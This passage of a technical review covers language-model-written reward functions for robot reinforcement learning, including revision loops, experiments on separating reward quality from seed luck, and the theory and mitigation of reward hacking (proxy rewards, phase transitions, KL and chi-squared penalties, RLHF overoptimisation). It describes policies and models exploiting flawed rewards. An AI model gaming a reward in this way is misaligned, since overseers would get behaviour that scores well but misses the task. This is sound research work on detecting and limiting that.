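Haiku wrote the single generated rewards from a basic prompt. In the revision loop, it also received the list of common mistakes, which covered bonuses at every step, confused action numbers and bonuses that were too small. The main results therefore can't separate the effect of this list from the effect of diagnosing a particular failure.

Wang and colleagues therefore tried two reduced versions. One kept the list and the training numbers but left out the warnings. In the other, they gave Haiku only the numbers and asked for a better function.

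| Task | Numbers, list and warnings | Numbers and list | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 97.6% | 87.6% | 68.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 86.7% | 70.7% | 11.5% |

Simply asking for another attempt helped little, and on KeyCorridor it did worse than the 31.2% from a single generated reward. Most of the gain came from the list, which accounts for 59 of the 75 points between the first and last columns on KeyCorridor and 19 of the 29 on DoorKey-8×8. The list's gain on DoorKey-8×8 could be due to chance.

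The warnings may have helped, but the evidence is weak. The full version's average success rate was 10 points higher than that of the version without warnings, and 9.9 of those points came from one DoorKey seed. On that seed, the full version succeeded in 100% of episodes and the version without warnings in 1%.

The hacking warning could also do harm. When the team removed it in a small test with three seeds, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, while success on DoorKey-8×8 hardly changed. They concluded that the warning had raised false alarms, which led Haiku to change rewards that were working. The earlier example of an agent with a 15% success rate shows how this could happen.

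The size of that effect is doubtful, though. In the same test, removing the rule for stalled learning lowered average success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%. That rule had never produced a warning, so the 53-point drop was evidently due to chance, and chance could also have produced the 29-point improvement.

The clearest false alarms came from the running and hopping robots. These tasks have no test for success, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. The robots' rewards were around 2,000, far above the cut-off, and every probe triggered a hacking warning. These warnings led Haiku to remove useful parts of the reward.

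Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares the two halves of a probe and warns if the average return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. This stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the results. The hopping robot mainly needed more training. It scored 882 after 1,600 episodes with the simulator's ordinary reward, compared with 525 after as many episodes with the original revision loop.

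*MIRA* (Zhang, Xu and Sun, 2025) reports better results on robot-control tasks in the same simulator, MuJoCo. Its system also monitors training and asks a language model to edit the reward when it detects trouble. But it trains a separate network to produce the reward as well, so the better results don't show how much the diagnosis helped.

### The test with matched prompts

A stricter experiment paired the first attempt with the revision loop and gave both the same detailed prompt, which included advice on avoiding common faults. Both also started from the same reward function and used the same random seed. There were ten pairs for each combination of model and task.

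| Model | Task | First reward | After revision | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 |

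None of the six changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive.

The result for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor shows how little a test of this size can detect. Revision improved four of the ten runs and left the other six unchanged, presumably because the first reward had already passed the 95% mark. If revision had no effect and each of the four changes was equally likely to go up or down, all four would go the same way in 2 of 16 cases. The p-value is therefore 0.125, which is above the 5% level even before the correction multiplies it by six.

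The experiment shows that a detailed prompt and a stronger model may remove much of the need for revision, though it doesn't show that revision is useless. With the detailed prompt, Haiku's first rewards did about 21 points better on each task than with the basic one, and Opus 5's did better still.

A simple search also did as well as diagnosis. Haiku wrote two rewards, the program picked the better one after a probe, and Haiku wrote two revisions using only the training numbers. The search reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the diagnostic loop with the same detailed prompt, number of model calls and total episodes. Neither difference was statistically clear.

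### Bad code or an unlucky run

A low score can come from a bad reward or from bad luck in training. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took five generated rewards and trained a policy on each with the same five random seeds, making 25 runs per task. They then estimated how much of the variance in the scores came from each source:

| Task | Reward code | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
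| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper (the hopping robot) | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes cases where a reward works with some seeds and fails with others, along with any other randomness. With only five rewards and five seeds, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the reward's share runs from 66% to 100% on DoorKey-8×8, but from 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor.

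On DoorKey-8×8, an engineer learns almost nothing new from a second run with the same reward, so the computing time is better used on another reward. A single reward succeeded in 58.3% of episodes on average, and the scores varied so widely that most rewards probably worked either almost perfectly or hardly at all. If 58.3% of rewards work, the chance that at least one of three does is 1 − 0.417³, or about 93%. Generating three independent rewards and using the one with the best probe gave a success rate of 92.3%.

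Robot tasks may need a different balance. If c is the reward code's share of the variance in single runs, and each reward gets m runs with separate seeds, then the share of the variance in the average scores that comes from the rewards themselves is:

c / (c + (1 − c)/m)

On Reacher, where c is 0.19, this is 19% with one run per reward and about 54% with five. On Hopper it takes 13 runs per reward to reach 50%. Picking the best of 16 rewards after one run each, as Eureka does, would be sound on DoorKey-8×8 but mostly luck on Hopper. Training every reward on the same seeds helps, because a seed that is lucky for all the rewards then gives none an advantage.

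Nobody has published this split for a long manipulation task with generated rewards. An engineer could start with a small version of the same experiment, perhaps three rewards with three seeds each. If each reward gives similar results on all three seeds, the engineer can try more rewards with one run each. If the results for one reward range from failure to success, comparing rewards on one run each will be misleading.

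### What to do about a high reward and a low success rate

The thresholds above don't carry over to other tasks, but an engineer can use the same evidence directly:

1. Check the success signal first. Put the simulator into a finished state, or replay a successful demonstration, and confirm that the signal registers a success. If it never does, the apparent hacking may be a false alarm like those with the running robot.
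2. Record the total from each reward term in every episode, and how often the term applies. Eureka's feedback to GPT-4 includes similar figures. A term that applies at almost every step and supplies most of the total suggests flooding. A term that never applies, or applies after the wrong action, suggests an interface error.
3. Count how many episodes reach each stage, early and late in the run. If more of them are reaching later stages, train for longer before changing anything. In a small test on KeyCorridor, 800-episode probes led to 100% success and 500-episode probes to only 40%.
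4. Watch the failed episodes with the highest rewards. The average may hide the fact that the policy has found two or three different ways to collect reward.
5. Calculate the total reward for the behaviour in the video and for finishing the task, including the discount and the rule for ending an episode. If the unwanted behaviour earns more, correct the reward. If finishing earns more, the policy hasn't learned to finish yet, and it may need more guidance or an easier starting position.
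6. Change one term at a time. Train policies on the old and new versions with the same few seeds, and keep the old version unless the success rate clearly improves. A fall in the average reward is no cause for concern here, since removing a flood of small bonuses should lower it.

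## How hard to optimise a reward that may be wrong

An engineer can correct only the faults that someone has found, and a generated reward probably contains others. Krakovna and colleagues warned that such faults can do more harm as learning algorithms improve. Longer training can also make them more harmful, so that a robot gets worse at its job while its reward keeps rising.

Theorists call the written reward a *proxy* because it stands in for the *true reward*, which measures what the designer wants. In robot tasks, the success signal is usually the closest thing to a true reward, although it also leaves out some of what the designer wants.

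### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition. Let J(π) be the average return of policy π. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π), but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

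That protection disappears once the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, it earns 0.5 under both rewards. If it always cleans the kitchen, and the attic 40% of the time, it earns 0.4 under the proxy but 1.4 in true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, across all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The result still holds when only near-optimal policies are considered.

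The staged reward of Yang and colleagues, (k + p)/K, is hackable in this sense. In a five-stage task, a policy that always completes four stages but never finishes the task ends each episode with a reward of 0.8. A policy that finishes the task in 60% of episodes and makes no progress in the rest averages 0.6. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the average reward but lowers the success rate from 60% to zero.

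However, a policy that always finishes gets 1, so the best policy under this reward is still the right one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, because their definition counts any pair of policies, including pairs that training would never produce. Their result means an engineer can't write a staged reward that is safe at every point in training unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Potential-based shaping meets that condition relative to the task reward.

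The outlook is better when someone chooses from a fixed list of policies, such as ten saved copies from one training run. Skalse and colleagues proved that for finite lists, an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result, excluding some special cases. With only two policies, for example, two rewards that each favour one of them must rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders. The theorem doesn't show that a particular generated reward is unhackable.

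### What happened as agents became more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four simulators, which covered road traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained policy networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and scored them on the true reward.

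On five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. On four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size, where the policy changed to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway, and the proxy used average speed in place of average journey time. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the merging car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars already on the highway outnumbered those waiting, but the waiting cars never completed their journeys.

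Pan and colleagues call these changes *phase transitions*. They matter because a series of tests on smaller networks may show steady improvement but no sign of how the next size up will behave.

Longer training had a similar effect in the Atari game. One proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, and the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. More precise actions also lowered the true reward in the traffic simulator.

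These experiments don't show how often generated robot rewards fail this way, because the researchers chose proxies with known flaws, and four of the nine caused no drop. But they show that a reward that worked with one network and training budget needs retesting if either changes.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Economists and computer scientists often call this pattern Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for it in grids, trees and randomly generated tasks, all much smaller than a robot task. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 tests, which covered varied rewards and settings.

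Their explanation is geometric, and a simplified robot shows how it works. Suppose the robot spends a share x of its time placing objects and a share y holding them, and is idle for the rest. Then x + y cannot exceed 1. Let the two rewards be:

true reward = 3x + y

proxy reward = x + 3y

The robot starts out idle. Training moves it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which increases x and y in the ratio 1 to 3. Both rewards rise until the robot has no idle time left, at x = 0.25 and y = 0.75. From there, the proxy can rise only if the robot gives up placing for holding:

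| Point in training | Placing | Holding | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No idle time left | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Best proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In a real task, the coordinates are the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state, known as its *occupancy measure*. Training can run into many more limits, and each forces a change of direction that may lower the true reward. The risk is smaller when the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions.

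### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues turned this picture into a stopping rule. It requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when:

gain in proxy return ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy

In the example, the proxy has length √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, and its angle to the true reward is about 53 degrees. The first leg of training gains 3.16 per unit of distance and the second gains 1.41. With θ set to 53 degrees, the threshold is 2.53, so training stops at the turn, where the gain drops below it. If the engineer is too confident and sets θ to 20 degrees, the threshold is only 1.08, so training continues into the harmful second leg.

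The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it is cautious because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall. It lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It would also be hard to use on a robot arm, where nobody knows the angle and estimating occupancy takes many attempts.

A cruder method that suits most robot tasks is to save the policy at regular intervals, test each copy from new starting positions, and keep the one that scores best on the success signal. These tests show when a policy has learned the task and later stopped doing it, but they miss any decline that the success signal doesn't measure, such as rougher handling. On long tasks, success may stay at zero for most of the run while the policy is still learning the early stages, so a score of zero is not by itself a reason to stop training.

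Signs of reward hacking are less reliable without a success signal. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their action choices with those of a trusted policy, but each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. In language-model training, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the network's updates grew larger when hacking began, but it warns that this sign may mislead for some rewards.

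### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another restraint lets training continue but penalises the policy for moving too far from one that already behaves acceptably. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to such a *base policy*. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy meets, and hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This is less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues, since a fall in true reward during training doesn't count as hacking as long as it stays above the base policy's level.

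Their main theorem gives a minimum for the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured from the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The correlation is r, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward must improve by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the minimum is −0.25, so the policy may have become worse.

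Most language-model training uses a different penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons why it may be too weak. First, KL penalises a new policy less for visiting states that the base policy rarely visited. If the new policy spends 10% of its time in a state where the base policy spent 0.1%, that state adds about 10 to χ² but only about 0.46 to a KL divergence over the same occupancy. Second, small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

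They compared the penalties on versions of Pan and colleagues' simulators. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, where values closer to zero are better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
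| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but only the χ² penalty clearly improved on the base policy in all three. These results use the best strength of each penalty, which an engineer could find only by measuring the true reward. The glucose task also shows that which reward counts as the proxy depends on the stated goal. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues used health as the true goal and a proxy that favoured cheaper treatment.

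Later papers have strengthened the theory. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst true reward that the known correlation allows and train the policy to do well under it. Their lower bound on the improvement is tighter, guaranteeing 0.8 instead of 0.5 in the first example above. They report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead corrects the proxy using feedback and proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the repaired proxy does at least as well as the reference policy.

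A suitable base policy is hard to find for a long robot task. Laidlaw and Liu's guarantees cover only policies that stay within the states and actions that the base policy sometimes reaches. If the base policy has never picked up the second shoe, the guarantees don't protect against a faulty reward for placing that shoe. A policy trained on demonstrations of the whole task would be a better base than one trained on only the first two stages. RoboHorizon's imitation loss already acts as a similar restraint, but without these guarantees.

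A strong penalty can also limit how much a policy improves. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that a stronger KL penalty lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 in a language-model setting, because it pulled the policy back towards a worse starting point.

### Taking the lowest of several rewards

An engineer who has three generated rewards can also use the lowest of the three at each step. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this should prevent over-optimisation as long as at least one of the rewards doesn't overestimate the true reward. If each reward has an independent 10% chance of containing a particular loophole, all three will contain it in only 1 case in 1,000. But rewards written by one language model from one prompt aren't independent, and a mistake that appears in all of them also appears in the minimum.

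Taking the minimum can also remove the guidance that staged rewards are meant to provide. If one of the three rewards is 0 until the robot grasps the cube, and the others are positive as it approaches, the minimum is 0 throughout the approach. The rewards also need similar scales. If one runs from 0 to 13 and another from −1 to 0, the minimum is always the second.

Gentler combinations are possible. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several of them are cases of one formula:

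combined reward = −β × log(average of e^(−reward/β))

With rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, a very large β gives their mean, 0.6, a β of 0.2 gives about 0.31, and a β close to zero gives their minimum, 0.1. Intermediate values of β may suit robots better, since *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) notes that planning for the worst case often leads to mediocre performance in every case. Both papers concern language models, so this use of β needs testing on robots.

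### Penalties for force and jerk

Nothing in the methods above specifically protects a fragile object. A direct way to do that is to subtract a penalty when the robot exceeds a physical limit:

penalty = λ × (measured value − limit)² when above the limit, otherwise 0

The measured value could be contact force or *jerk*, which is how quickly the robot's acceleration changes. The weight λ is hard to choose because the robot can avoid every such penalty by standing still. Suppose the reward is the negative distance from an object to its target, which is 20 centimetres away. A motionless robot gets −0.2 per step. With λ at 1, a robot whose clumsy grasp attempts exceed the jerk limit by 0.5 gets −0.2 − 0.25 = −0.45. Until one of those attempts moves the object, the robot gets more reward by standing still.

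An engineer could let the policy learn the task first and then raise the weight λ gradually, checking that the success rate doesn't fall. Another option is constrained reinforcement learning, which limits the total violation instead of giving it a weight. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this moves the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints.

### A small test on generated rewards

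A student project for a Stanford course appears to be the only direct test of these restraints on generated manipulation rewards. It isn't peer-reviewed. Its pages are dated 2025, but it cites a paper from July 2025, so it may come from the following year's course.

The students used two simulated tasks: picking up an object and moving it to a target, and sliding an object to a target. GPT-4o wrote one reward in a single attempt and another through Eureka-style revision. They then tried a KL penalty for diverging from a policy trained on a sparse reward, the minimum of three generated rewards, and penalties for jerk and other physical measures. They tested each policy on 100 episodes and seem to have trained only one policy per setting.

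In the table, "correlation" is between an episode's total reward and whether the episode succeeded. "Jerk" is the share of steps at which the robot's command changed by more than a set limit, a rough substitute for physical jerk.

| Version | Pick and place: success | Correlation | Jerk | Slide: success | Correlation | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 37% | 0.88 | 31.8% | 14% | 0.28 | 8.8% |
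| Revised reward | 52% | 0.96 | 24.4% | 64% | 0.87 | 14.3% |
| KL penalty | 93% | 0.72 | 57.5% | 58% | 0.87 | 9.9% |
| Minimum of three | 4% | 0.97 | 0.0% | 52% | 0.79 | 9.5% |
| Physical penalties | 3% | 0.99 | 0.1% | 62% | 0.82 | 4.8% |

The KL penalty gave the best success rate on pick-and-place but more than doubled the jerk. Making the penalty ten times stronger cut success from 93% to 17% on pick-and-place and from 58% to 6% on sliding. At 100 times the original strength, success fell to 4% and 0%. A policy held close to a good reference policy should also perform well, so either the reference was weak at these tasks or the strong penalty disrupted learning. The project doesn't report the reference policy's success rate, which makes the 93% hard to explain.

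The minimum and the physical penalties almost eliminated both jerk and success on pick-and-place. The physical penalties also raised the share of steps with an excessively large command, the project's other measure of gentleness, from 15.5% to 59.2%. Jerk is defined here by changes in the command, so a robot that pushes steadily at full strength has none. On sliding, the physical penalties reduced both kinds of violation and hardly affected success.

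The students use the correlation to measure how well a reward matches the goal, but it isn't enough on its own. If four episodes out of 100 succeed and earn 10 each, and the other 96 earn nothing, the correlation is 1 even though the robot almost always fails. The correlation also can't reveal loopholes that the policy hasn't found. Even in behaviour that policies had already learned, Pan and colleagues found reward hacking alongside strong positive correlations between the proxy and true rewards. GPT-4o's first pick-and-place reward included a bonus for being at the target, so some of its correlation with success was built in.

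A low correlation is ambiguous too. The first sliding reward was the negative distance to the target, minus a small penalty for large commands. Without that penalty, a robot that does nothing for 50 steps with the target 20 centimetres away would score −10. A robot that slides the object 60 centimetres at a steady speed and reaches the target after 40 steps would score about −12. The failed attempt scores higher only because its target was closer. A correlation of 0.28 could therefore partly reflect differences between starting positions.

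The rise from 0.28 to 0.87 is also hard to interpret because each figure comes from a different policy's attempts. To compare the rewards, the students could have scored the same attempts with both rewards. They could also have strengthened the test by training several policies per setting, reporting how well the reference policy does alone, and comparing jerk only among successful attempts.

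## When the robot completes the task in an unwanted way

Lee and colleagues wanted a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. A policy trained on a Eureka reward threw the package instead. The simulator counted this as success, and Eureka's policies for the task had a success rate of 95%.

The robot can succeed by throwing the package because the printed code for the success signal only checks whether the package is within 10 centimetres of the target horizontally. It does not check the package's height, its speed or the position of the robot's hands. A package flying over the target therefore counts as a success, and the episode ends before it lands. The package is also fairly easy to throw, since the same code describes it as an 80-centimetre cube weighing only 2.56 kilograms.

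A reward for success alone would even favour the throw, because a throw is quicker than a careful push and the discount factor of 0.98 used for this task makes later rewards smaller. A reward of 1 is worth 0.67 if it arrives after 20 steps and 0.13 after 100.

The success rate doesn't show whether a policy always pushes or always throws, however many episodes are measured. That requires measuring *instruction alignment*, which is how closely the behaviour follows the whole instruction, including how the task should be done.

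The package task comes from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks that had no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them. The benchmark's hand-written rewards were designed before these instructions existed, which partly explains their low alignment scores.

### Revising a reward from video

Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent (RDA) to find and correct this kind of behaviour. It keeps Eureka's cycle of writing, training and revising, but adds a *vision-language model*, which accepts images as well as text. The model is GPT-5, and it does every job except the training:

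1. It reads the instruction, the simulator code and a picture of the scene, and splits the task into about five to ten subtasks.
2. It writes several reward functions, four for a ManiSkill task or eight for a HumanoidBench task. Each is a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks.
3. The program trains a policy on each function, sometimes starting from the best policy of the previous round.
4. GPT-5 looks at images from three episodes per policy, along with the reward code and the value of each term. It gives every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the mark.
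5. The program averages the marks and keeps the reward with the highest average. GPT-5 summarises the failures that recur.
6. GPT-5 rewrites at most one subtask, then revises the reward code to address the failures. The search runs for five rounds.

In one published example, the humanoid leaned its torso against the package and pushed it that way. GPT-5 gave the subtask "place both hands on the rear face" a mark of 0.5, and rewrote it to require both palms to stay on the package throughout the push. In the new code, the rewards for moving the package are multiplied by this number:

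two-hand score = the lower of the left-hand and right-hand scores

If one hand is in place and the other hangs free, averaging their scores would still give about half the reward, while using the lower score gives almost nothing. A robot that throws the package also loses these rewards once its hands are far from the package. The revision notes don't mention a similar limit on the success bonus, so a throw that reaches the target may still earn the bonus.

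However, the hand scores depend mainly on each hand's distance from the centre of the rear face, and don't measure contact. Two palms placed firmly 20 centimetres either side of the centre score only about 0.36 out of 1, while two hands hovering near the centre score more. Someone could find this problem by working through the code with a few hand positions, but not by watching the video.

In another part of the example, GPT-5 reported that the package stopped very close to the target and stayed there until the episode ran out, without registering success. It suggested that the robot lacked precision. The printed first reward has a fault that would produce the same behaviour, although its terms have different names, so it may belong to a different candidate. Under this reward, a robot standing behind a stationary package just outside the 10-centimetre limit earns at least 0.24 per step from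 three of the terms, or about 12 over a long wait. Finishing the task earns a single reward of at most about 9 and ends the episode. GPT-5's revision notes cover hand contact but not this fault.

The feedback was more useful in the task of plugging in a charger. GPT-5 found that the robot held the charger about a centimetre from the socket and never pushed it in, because the reward for getting closer had levelled off. The revised code adds a reward term that rises sharply over the last centimetre.

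### Better alignment, but not always more success

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 ManiSkill tasks and four HumanoidBench tasks, with three training seeds each. They gave Eureka the same language model, instructions and computing budget. A separate model, GPT-4.1, used videos to rate how well the final policies followed the instruction. The table gives the averages and the most informative individual results, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

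| Task | RDA success | Eureka success | RDA alignment | Eureka alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 ManiSkill tasks | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Plug in a charger | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Stack a cube | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Insert a peg from the side | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Average of 4 HumanoidBench tasks | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Push an object | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
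| Deliver the package | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Open a door and leave | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Basketball lay-up | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The package result is the best evidence for RDA. RDA's policies delivered the package about as reliably as Eureka's and followed the instruction much better. During the search, success reached 100% early, while alignment started at 0.30 and rose to 0.68 over later rounds.

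Across all 16 tasks, RDA succeeded more often than Eureka on four, less often on five and equally often on seven. Its small lead on ManiSkill comes entirely from the charger task, without which Eureka leads 0.95 to 0.92. With three seeds, a score of 0.67 probably means two training runs worked and one failed, so most of these differences depend on a single run. On HumanoidBench, the basketball task accounts for about four-fifths of Eureka's lead.

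RDA's way of choosing rewards may also lower its success rate, because it averages the marks for all subtasks and gives the final one no extra weight. The package run that stopped just short of the target received marks of 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 0.64. A robot that stood up properly, walked behind the package and threw it onto the target might receive 1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5. RDA would then keep the reward that produced the failed push. Someone who needs the robot to complete the task and to do it in the intended way could first discard every policy below a minimum success rate, then choose among the rest on alignment.

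Lee and colleagues tested which parts of RDA mattered by adding them to Eureka one at a time on the charger and package tasks. Reusing the best earlier policy raised average alignment from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding image analysis raised it to 0.82, and splitting the task into subtasks raised it to 0.84. The subtasks also raised success from 0.83 to 1.00, but one failed run in six would account for that difference.

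The improvement requires a lot of computation. One search took 20 to 40 hours of GPU time for a ManiSkill task and 240 to 360 hours for a HumanoidBench task.

### How far to trust the video scores

RDA searches for rewards that GPT-5 rates highly, and GPT-4.1 then scores the result. Lee and colleagues used the older model for scoring to reduce bias. It gets only the video and the instruction, while GPT-5 also gets the reward values. But both models come from OpenAI and may miss the same problems, and Eureka did not have a model look at the behaviour when choosing its rewards. RDA should therefore have some advantage on this measure. Lee and colleagues report no human ratings to check the scores against.

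One reason to doubt the alignment scores is that RDA's policies have a perfect 1.00 on the basketball task, although they never scored a basket. Lee and colleagues say that the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it. Either GPT-4.1 misjudged the videos or the published number is wrong. Leaving this task out reduces RDA's lead in alignment on HumanoidBench from 0.23 to 0.14. The charger policies also have a perfect alignment score, but a third of their attempts failed. That task requires the plug to be within 5 millimetres of its final position, which may be too small a distance to see in the videos.

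The scores don't fit the described method either. According to the paper, GPT-4.1 marks each video from 1 to 5, and the team averages 60 marks per task and divides by 5. The lowest possible score would be 0.2, but many published scores are lower. All 64 scores for individual tasks and methods also match multiples of 1/24 to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely with 60 marks on a five-point scale. The team probably used fewer marks or a coarser scale than the paper describes.

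A robot walking project provides a better test of video scoring because it also measured the behaviour directly. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, describe a system that revises rewards after a model watches videos of the trained robot. Three other video models then rated the final policies from 1 to 5, and the simulator supplied a separate measure of how well each policy performed the requested gait. These are some of the results for a four-legged robot told to trot, which means moving diagonally opposite legs together:

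| Method that wrote the reward | Rating from video models | Accuracy from simulator data |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| LAPP, which learns from a language model's preferences | 3.94 | 0.0% |

The video models gave almost the same rating to policies with accuracies of 86.8% and 9.8%. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings can't establish whether the legs are moving correctly. But poor leg movement might not be the cause of the low accuracy. Accuracy is the product of scores for staying up, matching the requested speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly, so a robot with a perfect trot at the wrong speed would also score badly. The instruction asked for steady forward movement too, so the models missed a problem in either case.

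The simulator's measure was also incomplete. People who compared videos of three gaits preferred ROOT's policies to the pooled alternatives in 51% to 63% of comparisons, even for the two gaits on which another method had clearly higher measured accuracy. For those two gaits, the measure was based mostly on which feet touched the ground together, but the instructions also asked for a low body and a crab-like or spider-like style.

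Even an unreliable video model can be useful during the search. In a version of ROOT without a record of earlier experiments, adding video feedback raised average accuracy from 1.9% to 10.7% on three gaits. The simulator measured accuracy, so this result doesn't depend on a video model's judgment. Keeping the record helped much more, raising accuracy to 51.2%. The team apparently ran one search per setting, and it leaves manipulation to future work.

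### Asking for safety, or commenting afterwards

Another approach is to put some of the missing requirements in the prompt. DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up to Eureka, prompts the language model for safe behaviour when it writes the reward, and tests the resulting policies on real robots. Lee and colleagues cite it as evidence that such prompts make rewards harder to hack. A sentence about safety is easy to add, but it covers only behaviour that the model associates with safety. It may not rule out throwing a light box in an empty room, which breaks the instruction without being obviously dangerous.

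People often notice what they failed to specify only when they see the robot perform the task. *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues) therefore has a person watch a video of the robot and comment in ordinary words, such as "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." GPT-4o uses images from the video and the earlier comments to rewrite the new comment so that it makes sense on its own, then plans the stages of a new reward. A second model, o1-mini, writes the code and several variants of it. After training, the same person picks the best policy from videos and says whether it is an improvement.

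The team collected 116 comments in 35 sequences, using five simulated environments. Three environments involved longer tasks, such as sorting objects into bins, and accounted for 36 of the comments. Satisfaction rose after 86% of all comments and 89% of those on the longer tasks. Eureka and Text2Reward did about as well as the team's system when a person was correcting a mistake, but worse when the person changed what the robot should do. Srivastava and colleagues gave each system one attempt per comment, whereas Eureka and Text2Reward were designed for several rounds of feedback on a fixed goal.

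In about a third of cases in the experiment, people chose a policy that did not have the highest success rate. One person asked the robot to push a ball along the table to a spot beside a bin. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up and placed it there. The person preferred a policy that pushed the ball gently but never got it to the target, so its success rate was zero.

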